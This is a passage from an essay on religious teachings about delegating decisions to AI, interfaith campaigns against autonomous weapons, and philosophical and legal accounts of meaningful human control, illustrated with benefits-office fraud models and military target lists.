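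The 2023 resolution does not mention weapons or ask for human control of particular decisions. It matters here mainly for its account of human worth. The delegates complained that society often defines humanity by its "capacities" rather than by a status granted by God. They also expected AI to surpass people at some tasks. Evidence that machines reason well, or even have something like feelings, would therefore do little damage to their account of dignity. The Vatican departments also say that dignity does not depend on ability, but much of their case against machine judgment rests on abilities they say machines lack, such as self-awareness and conscience. Evidence that machines have those abilities could weaken that case. The 2019 evangelicals took a similar risk when they denied that technology could ever have moral agency.

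The ERLC guide is stricter about sermons than the 2019 statement is about lethal force. It says it is generally "unwise and unethical" for a pastor to let AI replace the work of preparing a sermon, and it advises pastors to study the passage before consulting the software. A benefits office could follow the same order by having the clerk reach a view on the file before seeing the flag.

Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that two evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump in 2025 in favour of rapidly developing useful AI tools, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". By control they meant humanity's ability to restrain a powerful technology, which a country could keep while still letting software decide who gets a loan.

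### Orthodox and Anglican churches

Orthodox churches govern themselves, and no bishop can teach for all of them as a pope can for Catholics. Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople, who ranks first in honour among their bishops, has often spoken about AI. In remarks collected by a lay order that supports him (Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate, 2026), he asks for respect for dignity and freedom, and for "moral discernment and direction" alongside research. Newsday reported that in May 2025 he warned of an "impending robotocracy" and upheld "the absolute priority of the person over systems".

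Bartholomew comes closest to Leo in a passage quoted in Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate's *Technology and AI*. He fears that the unique person, made in God's image, "shrinks into a set of data", and that the machine's "cold efficiency" will replace human judgment and its compassion. He does not say in these remarks which decisions people must keep. Nicolaidis and Costache, two scholars of science and Orthodoxy, ask whether the church's official documents allow for an Orthodox position on AI, "albeit by extrapolation".

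Orthodox and Catholic bishops in Canada were more specific when they met in Toronto in June 2026 to discuss Leo's encyclical and several Orthodox responses to it. OrthoChristian's *Orthodox and Catholic bishops say AI cannot replace human relationships* (2026) reports that they worried about the speed of AI and people's tendency to treat its output as objective. They insisted that humans remain accountable for "AI-influenced decisions." The word "influenced" covers the clerk who follows a recommendation as well as the software that acts alone.

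The Church of England joined the Rome Call, according to Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*. In a 2025 motion to the Anglican Church of Canada, members of its General Synod raised questions about the church's own use of AI, asking whether a priest may preach a sermon written entirely by ChatGPT and whether the church should replace staff with AI.

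### Agents and wrongdoers in Jewish law

Jewish law has a detailed doctrine of agency, which covers who may act for someone else and who is responsible for the result. Normally an agent's act counts as the act of the person who sent him, so people can buy property or even marry through an agent. The agent must be legally competent, which excludes young children and seems to exclude machines.

The rabbis of the Talmud, the main collection of Jewish legal debate, made an exception for wrongdoing. If one man sends another to steal, the thief is liable and the sender generally is not, because the thief should have obeyed God rather than the sender. Applied carelessly to machines, this rule would let a commander blame the weapon.

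Two rabbis in the Talmud limited an exception in Jewish law that frees a person from liability when an agent does wrong on their behalf. Ravina held that it applies only if the agent is personally bound by the commandments. Rav Sama held that it applies only if the agent can choose whether to carry out the task. They were discussing a courtyard, which in Jewish law can acquire objects for its owner even though it has no will. A machine is not bound by the commandments, and if it cannot choose either, the person who used it is liable under both rabbis' reasoning.

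A passage in the Mishnah, the older law code on which the Talmud comments, supports the opposite conclusion. If a man sends out a fire in the hands of a child or someone of unsound mind and it does damage, a human court cannot make him pay, though he is liable in the eyes of heaven. The case closely resembles Sparrow's comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers. The more a machine resembles a child rather than a courtyard, the harder it is for a human court to hold its user liable, and the more likely it is that only God can. A rabbi who wanted courts to be able to act would therefore have a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to oppose autonomous weapons.

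None of this bans delegation. Jewish law also treats saving life as a duty that overrides nearly every other commandment. A believer could use that duty to defend a system that shoots down incoming rockets automatically, because a rocket may arrive before anyone can approve the interception.

### Trust and judgment in Islam

In the Qur'an, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it, and human beings accept it. Muslims have concluded from this that people hold their powers as trustees and must account to God for how they use them. A machine has accepted no trust, so whoever deploys it is still the trustee. This is close to the evangelicals' argument from God's judgment. Under either argument, a minister will answer for the fraud model, but neither settles whether she may use it.

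The Islamic tradition on judges is more restrictive. According to a well-known saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, a judge who knows the truth and rules by it will go to paradise, while one who knowingly rules unjustly or who rules in ignorance will go to hell. Classical jurists therefore required a judge to be a sane adult of upright character who knew the law. If knowledge means grasping the reasons for a ruling, software would be ruling in ignorance even if its verdicts were always correct.

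That is close to Leo's view that accuracy does not make a moral judge, but it has a different scope. It concerns who is qualified to hold an office, so it would apply to a minor property dispute in court as well as to an execution, but it has little bearing on a bank or an employer, since neither is a court. Leo's prohibition depends instead on how grave and permanent the consequences are.

Muslims also distinguish a judge's ruling, which binds the parties, from a fatwa, a scholar's opinion on a question of religious law, which normally does not. A fatwa from a chatbot is therefore more like a recommendation than a decision. But people usually ask for a fatwa because they cannot work out the answer themselves, so they may be no more able to reject a bad one than a clerk who sees that a system has flagged a case but not why.

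### Intention in Buddhist and Hindu thought

In the early Buddhist scriptures, the Buddha identifies intention with karma, meaning action that has moral consequences for the person who does it. A machine without intentions therefore produces no karma, but the people who use it do. Early commentators included ordering a killing and setting a fixed device, such as a trap, among the ways a person can take life. An autonomous weapon is a more elaborate trap, so on this view the person who sets it to kill commits the killing.

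Judging an act by its intention deals well with deliberate killing but less well with accidents. If an officer sends out a weapon to find tanks and it hits a school bus, he did not intend the deaths. A Buddhist can still fault him for carelessness, though perhaps not for killing.

The argument also gives no special reason to oppose autonomous weapons. Someone who fires a rifle intends to kill too, and the first Buddhist precept forbids taking life by either method. Perhaps this is why Soka Gakkai International, a lay Buddhist movement that began in Japan, used a different argument when it joined a campaign against these weapons. The joint statement that Soka Gakkai International (2021) quotes appeals to the "inalienable dignity of the human person", language that would also fit in a papal letter.

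In the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture set on a battlefield, the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna to do his duty without attachment to the results, and to be the instrument of a larger purpose. Krishna is teaching a man to master his desires. A machine has no anger or ambition to master, so its detachment is not an achievement and does not make it the perfect soldier by Krishna's standard. The responsibility stays with the person who must decide whether the fight is a duty at all.

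### Joint declarations against autonomous weapons

Religious groups have cooperated most on weapons. PAX (2014), a Dutch peace organisation, drew up an interfaith declaration with the Catholic movement Pax Christi International and planned to launch it at the UN in Geneva on 13 November 2014. More than 70 religious leaders, representatives and organisations had signed it by then, including the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu.

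The signatories were mostly Christian. The exceptions on PAX's list as of 12 May 2015 include Rabbi Awraham Soetendorp of The Hague, the Buddhist monk Halyale Wimalarathana, and Jawad al-Khoei, who led a Muslim foundation in London. Many Catholic bishops and heads of religious orders signed. Two signatories came from the Moscow Patriarchate and the Greek Orthodox Patriarchate of Jerusalem, but their signatures do not commit their whole churches.

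PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* called robotic warfare an affront to human dignity and "the sacredness of life". Most of its other objections could equally come from a secular campaign. It said the weapons could not tell civilians from combatants, would make it easier for leaders to start wars, and would leave nobody legally responsible for crimes.

The last claim seems to contradict the evangelicals, who hold people fully responsible for what their weapons do. The two views may be compatible, because the declaration concerns legal responsibility and the evangelicals wrote about moral responsibility. A commander could be guilty before God of something for which no court could convict him, though relatives of the dead might reasonably want a legal remedy.

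In February 2021 the World Council of Churches, Soka Gakkai International and Pax Christi Northern California issued a further appeal for meaningful human control over force. They wrote that meeting human suffering face to face "preserves the humanity of warfare", and that AI cannot match the human capacity for mercy (World Council of Churches, 2021). Religious groups had therefore brought mercy into this debate before Leo did.

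In 2023, fifteen Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations asked governments to outlaw autonomous weapons that target people and those that cannot be used "with meaningful human control", according to Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023). A weapon that targets people would then be illegal however well its operators controlled it, but a system that intercepts rockets could remain legal if its operators did control it. That would satisfy many believers who want automatic defences. Speakers from Christian, Muslim, Soka Gakkai and Bahá'í groups emphasised the sanctity of life when they discussed autonomous weapons at a UN meeting in August 2024, according to the World Council of Churches' *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons*.

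In April 2026, twenty American faith leaders wrote to the senior members of the armed services committees in Congress. They said that every great faith regards taking a life as grave, and that the decision "must never be delegated to a machine". The second statement does not follow from the first, because the 2019 evangelicals also thought killing was grave and still allowed AI a large part in it. Their complaint about existing policy is stronger. Axios (2026) reports that the faith leaders objected to the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it is ill-defined and the defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. Rocco adds in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* that they wanted clear, enforceable rules instead.

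### Who signed the Rome Call?

The Rome Call drew support from a wider range of faiths, but its demands were more limited. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined it at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. USCCB's *North Star* names the new signatories as Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weiss, of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, who was secretary general of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. The sheikh represented the forum's president, Abdallah bin Bayyah, who also chairs the Emirates' fatwa council.

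Rome Call's *AI Ethics* (2023) records what they said. The rabbi (whose name it spells Weisz) treated AI as a product of the wisdom God gives to people, and cited a Jewish blessing for it. He added that human creativity needs moral guidance from its Creator, without which AI could endanger humanity. Abdallah bin Bayyah said in a video message that Islam encourages people to seek knowledge, and that religions want innovators to respect human dignity and protect life. Neither man, in these remarks, asked that a human make any particular decision. Pope Francis did when he received the delegation that day. Speaking of asylum seekers, he told them it was unacceptable to entrust a decision on someone's "life and fate" to an algorithm.

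Leaders of Asian religions signed in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts sixteen new signatories and eleven religions, and names Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) omits the Zoroastrians and adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. Both lists end with "many other", so they do not necessarily conflict. Rabbi Ari Berman, president of Yeshiva University in New York, also went to sign, according to Queens Jewish Link's *Multifaith alliance of global religious and technology leaders signals commitment*.

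The organisers overstated the Rome Call's reach when they reasoned that it now represented most people on the planet because 85 per cent of the world's people identify with a religion and leaders of all major religions had signed. Most Hindus and Buddhists did not choose these leaders and have probably never heard of the document. The signatures also don't show support for everything the Holy See asks, because human control is not among the Rome Call's principles. The closest principle is responsibility, which one summary explains as the rule that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does.

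The organisers also presented a separate appeal that deals with weapons more directly. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal* (2024) objects to attacks "without the intervention of human judgment" and warns that states might leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. It bases its commitment on the Golden Rule, that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. This argument for human control is easy to understand but incomplete, because few people want to be killed by either a machine or a soldier. The rule may work better for a benefits office, where most officials would want someone to hear their side if they were the claimant.

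Jewish and Christian leaders issued another statement in Rome on 23 October 2025. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Rabbi David Bashevkin among the signatories. They complained that "authoritative AI systems are subordinating human judgment", which applies to a trusted fraud-detection model as much as to a weapon. But their firmest demand was that nobody develop superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public.

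### Which part is distinctively Catholic?

Nearly all of these groups believe that people remain responsible for what their machines do. In May 2026 Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, who heads the Pontifical Academy for Life, said that AI cannot decide on its own what is right and that "this responsibility remains ours". Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026) reports this as a Catholic position, but a Southern Baptist could fully agree with it.

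The ban on letting machines decide to kill has support in several religions, though the 2019 evangelicals stopped short of it. The evangelicals and Pillay also share the Catholic view that machines cannot be moral agents, but Leo draws more conclusions from it. He extends the prohibition beyond killing, sets a separate and more lenient rule for civil decisions, and uses subsidiarity to ask who should have power over the systems. Other religious leaders have asked for fairness and accountability in civil life, but they have seldom said which decisions a person must make.

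This affects the demand's political weight. Diplomats who want a treaty on autonomous weapons can cite Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist signatures. A legislator who wants a person to decide every benefits refusal can cite broad religious agreement that someone must be accountable, but would still have to argue that a person must make each decision. Even Leo's encyclical does not clearly require that.

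## What would make human control meaningful?

A person can approve every decision a system makes and still have no control over it. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and policy, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" with this problem in mind. The phrase appears in its April 2013 paper *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, published about seven months before Archbishop Tomasi first raised the subject in Geneva.

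A British minister told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine paper, the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and considered this legal if the software properly assessed the legal principles. Someone would still have chosen the mission, so a minister could perhaps have described that aircraft as under human control.

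Article 36 wanted humans to control each individual attack, rather than only set the parameters of a mission. The operator would need information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why any target had been suggested, and would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

Pressing a button is a positive action, but Article 36 later argued that it is not enough. Its briefing for members of parliament (Article 36, 2015) said control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Article 36 (2016) added that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. That person is present, and the weapon would not fire without them, but they contribute little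 or no judgment.

The 2016 paper also explained the insistence on individual attacks. The law of war requires commanders to judge each attack in the circumstances of the time. One attack may include several strikes, for instance on a column of tanks. But if a commander could treat a month of strikes across a province as a single attack, one judgment would formally cover all of them. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would encourage this. It argued that a weapon that covers a larger area or operates for longer is less predictable, and so less controlled, because people and vehicles move and the commander's information goes out of date.

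Other people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that the shortened phrase could refer to control over a weapon, some of its functions or an attack. In 2021 the Holy See's delegation asked for control "over weapon systems", which an army might claim to have if it could recall its drones at any time, even if nobody had considered a particular strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that earlier documents on autonomous weapons had mentioned human control, but Article 36 put it at the centre of the debate. Some states were more interested in human control than in a ban, though lawyers complain that accounts of it are too loose to enforce.

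### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define meaningful human control precisely. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of everyday responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbour sees a good reason to act but cannot respond to it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but they are the brainwasher's reasons.

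Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
- **Tracing:** what the system does leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands its capabilities and possible effects and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

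They explained tracking with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that a person knows something only if their belief follows the facts, so that it would have been different if the facts had been. Suppose a commander wants to avoid striking when children are near a target. A weapon tracks that reason if it would detect any children there and hold fire, and would not report children if there were none. Both conditions concern what the weapon would do, so a good record so far does not prove that it meets either of them.

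In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud model could make the same mistake if most of the fraudulent claims in its training data were filed late at night. It might do well in tests and then flag a nurse who files a claim at night after her shift.

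A system can meet either condition without the other. For example, the manager of a benefits office may know that her fraud model relies on the hour at which a claim is filed, use it because she has nothing better, and accept that claimants may blame her. The model's actions then trace back to her, but they do not track her reason for stopping payments, which is that the claimant is lying.

Suppose another office has software that reliably flags forged payslips of every kind and leaves genuine ones alone, so it tracks the office's reason for checking. Its developers know how it works but assume that any mistake will be the office's problem. The managers accept that they will be blamed but don't know what the software examines. No one both understands the software and accepts responsibility for its mistakes, so tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers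 who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

Their definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons count. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants. This seems right, and it makes the commander easy to convict, but it confirms that control alone does not make a system just.

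Tracing is also easy to satisfy, since it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the system's history, who might be an engineer who has never met a claimant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a theory of responsibility on which people can hand decisions to machines and remain responsible for them, so a benefits system with no clerks could meet both conditions. Leo XIV could probably accept this for routine approvals, but not for killing. Tracking requires evidence that the machine responds to the right things, which he mentions less often. This evidence matters because an officer can be accountable for a badly trained weapon and still have little control over it.

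### Four properties for engineers

Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly, so in *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) used tracking and tracing to derive four properties that are more practical. One of their examples is an employer that screens job applicants by recorded video. Software trained on videos of current employees and their performance reviews scores each applicant's facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer receives an explanation of them.

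The first property is an explicit boundary around the situations in which the system can and ought to operate. A hammer can injure someone, but people ought to use it only on nails. The hiring software's designers would have to ask both applicants and employers what matters to them, and might conclude that the software should not judge faces at all. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral part of the boundary will stay blurred because people disagree and much of what matters cannot be measured. They want humans, not the software, to decide when to depart from it.

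Next, the people and the software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If the employer uses "teamwork" to mean sharing credit, but the software has learned to associate it with smiling, the score doesn't measure what the employer uses it to judge. This employer also hoped for a more diverse workforce, which is unlikely to result because the software learned what a good employee looks like from the existing workforce.

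The third property concerns the balance between what people can do, what they may do and what they must answer for. In symbols:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they are unable to perform, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. A manager with the final say on hiring has authority, but if she signs off the software's list without assessing anyone, she lacks the ability to use it well, and holding her responsible for unfair rejections breaks this rule. An employer could fix this by giving her the recordings and time to watch them, or by holding whoever denied her these responsible. The rule gives a reason for the principle that blame should be proportional to control.

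Finally, explicit links must connect what the software does to what people decided. People who make a morally important choice, such as setting the pass mark, should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone investigating a rejection should be able to find the choices that led to it. This requires records, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that it may demand more than the original tracing condition did. The requirement is close to the verifiable chain of responsibility in Leo's encyclical, but it usefully adds that people should know of their responsibility before anything goes wrong.

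### Limits on the weapon, the place and the people

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) examined human control of weapons in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They observed that an autonomous weapon fires when something in its surroundings triggers it, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. They concluded that users need reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise real judgment and intention in each attack.

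Armies can pursue this in three ways, usually in combination:

- They can limit the weapon itself, by restricting what kind of target it attacks, how far it travels, how long it operates and how large an explosion it causes. It might also switch itself off if it leaves its area.
- They can control the surroundings by keeping civilians away, for example with an exclusion zone at sea, or fences and warnings on land.
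- They can arrange for people to supervise the weapon, veto its choice of target or deactivate it.

If one of these controls is weak, the others have to be stricter. A ship under attack by many missiles must respond faster than a person can approve each shot, but its commander can still restrict the defensive system to incoming missiles and use it only where there are no civilian aircraft. An enemy may jam the radio link an operator uses to supervise a drone, so an army should not rely on supervision alone.

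Perhaps the most important factor is whether the weapon attacks objects or people. A tank usually remains a lawful target throughout an attack, but a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight immediately becomes illegal to attack, and a sensor that recognises uniforms or body heat may not register the change. Boulanin and colleagues therefore thought that weapons aimed at people would probably need closer human involvement in all circumstances, possibly to the point of direct remote control.

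Supervision also takes more staff than an army might hope. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied how many people are needed to run robots safely:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

One staffing formula assigns one person to each vehicle and one to each payload (the equipment a vehicle carries), plus one safety officer for the whole group. One drone with one payload needs three people, and four such drones need nine. An army that buys autonomous drones mainly to save on crews has a reason to ignore this formula.

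The same kinds of limit would suit a benefits office. Managers could restrict a fraud model to claims above a certain sum and switch it off after six months unless someone shows that it works. They could exempt homeless families, for whom a wrongful delay would be especially dangerous, and let clerks reject the model's flags. Only the last of these limits depends on how attentive a busy clerk is.

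### Control before, during and after a decision

Much of this control takes place when nobody is in or on the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, a law article about the American military, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the idea of a loop was helpful for simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones. He writes that finding a human somewhere in the loop gives "some comfort" about accountability, but the comfort may be misplaced. It is probably better to ask what people can change at each stage of a system's life.

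Before a system goes into use, designers decide what it responds to, and officials decide whether to buy it, where to set the threshold and which cases to exclude. These choices affect thousands of people, and those who make them usually have weeks to think. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can also redesign the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if the city gives the car a separate lane.

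During use, a clerk can reject a flag and a supervisor can halt the software. This is the only stage at which someone can notice a fact the designers did not foresee, such as a claimant in a coma.

Afterwards, a claimant can appeal, auditors can look for patterns across many cases, and a minister can withdraw the system. These count as control because they change what the system does next. They may also affect earlier stages, since a manager who expects an audit is likely to set the threshold more carefully. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that it becomes clearer who is accountable for a failure if the people involved can prove that they carried out reasonable duties of control at the critical stage.

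The button and the hiring manager show that approving each decision is not sufficient for control, but it is not necessary either. A captain may control a ship's missile defences well by choosing when to switch them on and against what, even though nobody approves each shot. Britain's welfare department apparently lets software approve some advances automatically, and having a clerk click "yes" each time would give it little more control over them.

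Whether this holds for killing people is more disputed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a future weapon might attack without an operator and still be under meaningful control, but they doubt that current procedures would achieve this. Before launch, a commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its vulnerability to tampering, the likely presence of civilians and many other factors, and might be unable to do so. Boulanin and colleagues are stricter, holding that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace judgment about the particular attack at the point of use.

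The stricter view seems right when the targets are people, because a commander who launched a weapon two hours ago cannot have considered a man who is surrendering now. Leo XIV's argument from conscience would apply even if the weapon behaved exactly as its commander wished. So a person may owe it to the target to approve each decision, even if controlling the system doesn't require it.

### Turning the Holy See's adjectives into questions

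Leo wants human control over lethal force to be "effective, self-aware and responsible". In October 2026 he used "informed" instead of "self-aware". An inspector could not measure any of these qualities directly, but could ask five questions about the person who is supposed to be in control:

1. **Can they understand the grounds for the decision?** The inspector could ask a clerk why the system flagged a file, and what fact would show that the flag was wrong. A clerk who can only answer that the score was high is not informed.
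2. **Do they have enough time?** The inspector could compare the time clerks spend on each file with the time a careful colleague needs to decide similar files without the software. Tomasi asked for "reasonable and sufficient time" in 2013, and this comparison would give the phrase a number.
3. **Can they obtain other evidence?** If clerks see only the data that the software has already processed, they can repeat its reasoning but will struggle to find what it missed. Records would show how often they telephone a claimant or request a document.
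4. **Can they refuse without penalty?** Rejecting a recommendation should not take more paperwork than accepting it, or damage anyone's prospects. The inspector could slip some plainly mistaken flags into the queue and see whether clerks reject them.
5. **Can others identify them afterwards?** The record should show who decided, what they saw and what they could have done. The person should also know, when deciding, that the decision is theirs, which is probably what "self-aware" adds to "informed".

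Time, outside evidence and freedom to refuse all affect whether human control is effective. The planted mistakes in the fourth test are especially useful because they can show whether a clerk who never rejects a flag is careless, or is careful and has an excellent model.

A good result on one question can't make up for a bad result on another. A clerk who can see only the score gains little from having half an hour per file. Psychologists have studied whether real reviewers could pass, even in favourable conditions.

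The questions also apply to people who never see a file. If software approves payments automatically, the inspector should question the manager who set its threshold. Did she know roughly how many mistakes to expect? Could she have refused to use the software, or would her department have overruled her?

### Two benefits offices

Two offices might buy the same fraud model and each require a clerk to confirm every flag before a payment stops.

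In the northern office, a clerk reviews sixteen flagged claims a day, with half an hour for each. One claim is for help with rent. Her screen shows that the model flagged it because the rent is twice the usual amount for the street and the landlord's name appears on six other claims. She phones the claimant, who explains that he uses a wheelchair and that the landlord owns a building of adapted flats. The tenancy agreement confirms this. She rejects the flag with one click and a sentence of explanation. Her manager doesn't count rejections against her, and her name goes on the record. If she had stopped the payment, the letter to the claimant would have given the reason and told him whom to contact.

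In the southern office, a clerk has 240 flags a day, or two minutes for each. The same claim appears with a red "high risk" banner and no reason. The clerk could call the claimant, but the office records calls as time away from work. Confirming the flag takes one click, while rejecting it takes a form and a supervisor's signature. The manager ranks clerks by how much money they save. The clerk confirms the flag, and the claimant receives an unsigned letter.

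The northern office passes on all five questions and the southern office on none, although an organisation chart would show a human in the loop at both. At these rates, however, the northern office needs fifteen clerks to do the work of one in the south. It might reduce this staffing cost by raising the threshold so that the model flags fewer people, which would also spare some honest claimants a check. A minister who will neither fund more clerks nor accept fewer flags should not describe the clerks as a safeguard.

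In Britain, a model refers some claims for Universal Credit advances to employees for checking. The employees do not know which cases the model referred, so they could not explain why it flagged a claim. Their control can still be meaningful, because they have to find their own grounds for refusing a payment. Someone else in the department still needs to understand why the model selects certain people, because even a check that ends in payment can delay it.

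An office could also pass the test and still make bad decisions. The northern clerk might understand the file and refuse the claim because she dislikes the claimant. Having her name on the record makes it easier for the claimant to challenge her, but the five questions test only whether she has control, so an appeal has to deal with how she used it.

### A target list

Suppose software gives an officer forty names and the officer has two hours to approve or reject them, which is three minutes for each. The software reports that one man's phone is often close to the phones of known fighters. The officer can understand this, but it would also be true of a fighter's brother or doctor. To judge the grounds, the officer also needs to know how often the same pattern has pointed to someone innocent. If the software is a model whose reasons nobody can state, the officer fails on the first question,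 and more time would not help.

Three minutes may be enough to read a summary but is hardly enough to seek other evidence, such as camera footage or the opinion of an analyst who knows the district. The officer cannot telephone the man and ask him to explain, as the northern clerk did, and so has to look for the man's side of the case without his help. This is a reason to demand more time and more independent evidence than for a benefits claim. Sometimes the officer must decide quickly because an enemy is about to attack, but keeping up with the army's own software does not justify the same haste.

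An officer's freedom to refuse a strike depends on the commander. If headquarters expects thirty strikes a day, an officer who rejects most of the proposed strikes will have to explain the shortfall. If the army keeps records, it can easily identify the officer afterwards, but those records should also name whoever set the expected number of strikes.

Approving a strike also requires a separate judgment from approving a name. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from an association of experts who campaign on robotic weapons, say that a commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area when initiating a specific attack. That person should also be able to react to changes since the planning stage and take an active mental part in the attack. A man whom an officer approved as a target in the morning may have surrendered by the evening, or may be at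 home with his children. Somebody therefore has to pass the test again just before the strike, with current information and the power to call it off.

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish software that offers a list from which people choose, software that picks a target for people to approve, and weapons that attack unless someone intervenes. They warn that if people only rubber-stamp the machine's calculation, the system may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. An army that has two hours to review forty names would probably be rubber-stamping. It could do better if it had only four names, two officers assessed each one separately, and either officer could refuse approval.

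Audits could show afterwards whether the officers had noticed planted errors, and the army could withdraw software that kept identifying the wrong people. In a benefits office, such later controls can partly make up for weak earlier ones, because a claimant can appeal and recover the money. Someone killed in a strike has no such remedy, so the controls before and during the strike have to be good enough on their own.

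## Is the demand too vague to become a rule?

Governments can easily endorse meaningful human control because each can decide what it means. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagined three states that support the phrase. State X thinks an informed person must approve each action a weapon takes. State Y is content if an operator can watch the weapon and veto what it does. State Z thinks people exercised enough control when they wrote the software. All three could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control without giving up any weapons.

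State Z is only a slight exaggeration. Crootof cites an observer at the 2014 Geneva talks who heard an American delegate imply that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, since humans program them. In 2019 the states in the talks endorsed a principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. But Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that the consensus goes no further, and that even supporters of human control have not settled what it requires.

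If every state can interpret "meaningful human control" to suit itself, the phrase forbids nothing, and it might even do harm. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that it could appear to resolve the problem of autonomous weapons while being only "an empty platitude". A minister could tell parliament that the army's weapons were under meaningful human control, and few members would know how to question the claim.

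Making the demand more precise creates other problems. Horowitz and Scharre examined a proposal by ICRAC, an association of experts, that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. They pointed out that nobody can call back a thrown rock, and that commanders have lacked a perfect view of their targets since at least the invention of the catapult. Fighter pilots shoot at aircraft they cannot see, and at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot. A definition strict enough to exclude every doubtful case would outlaw weapons that few people object to, and loosening it to allow those weapons might allow nearly anything.

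Horowitz and Scharre's definition of meaningful human control has three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful. Proper design, testing and training must allow them to control the weapon effectively. Crootof replied that states would then argue about what counts as "informed", "sufficient" or "proper".

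Supporters of the phrase also disagree about whether it adds anything to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school that sees human control as a way to ensure armies obey the existing laws of war. A "maximalist" school holds that a weapon could comply with all those laws and still be illegal because no human properly controlled it. The Holy See belongs with the maximalists, since Archbishop Tomasi objected in 2014 even to a machine that might one day comply with the law.

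### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States prefers a different phrase to "meaningful human control". Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A requirement for human judgment is easier to meet than one for human control. A commander who thinks carefully before launching a weapon has exercised judgment, even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards. The word "appropriate" makes the requirement more flexible still. American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. On that reading, one decision made hours before the weapon finds anyone to attack might be enough for some weapons.

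But the directive is more demanding than its best-known phrase. Horowitz and Scharre list some of its other requirements, including tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits on operations, protection against tampering, and training for operators. Senior officials must also approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Engineers work from these requirements, while the vague phrase states an aim. Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but a weapon can still fail a test against an adaptive enemy.

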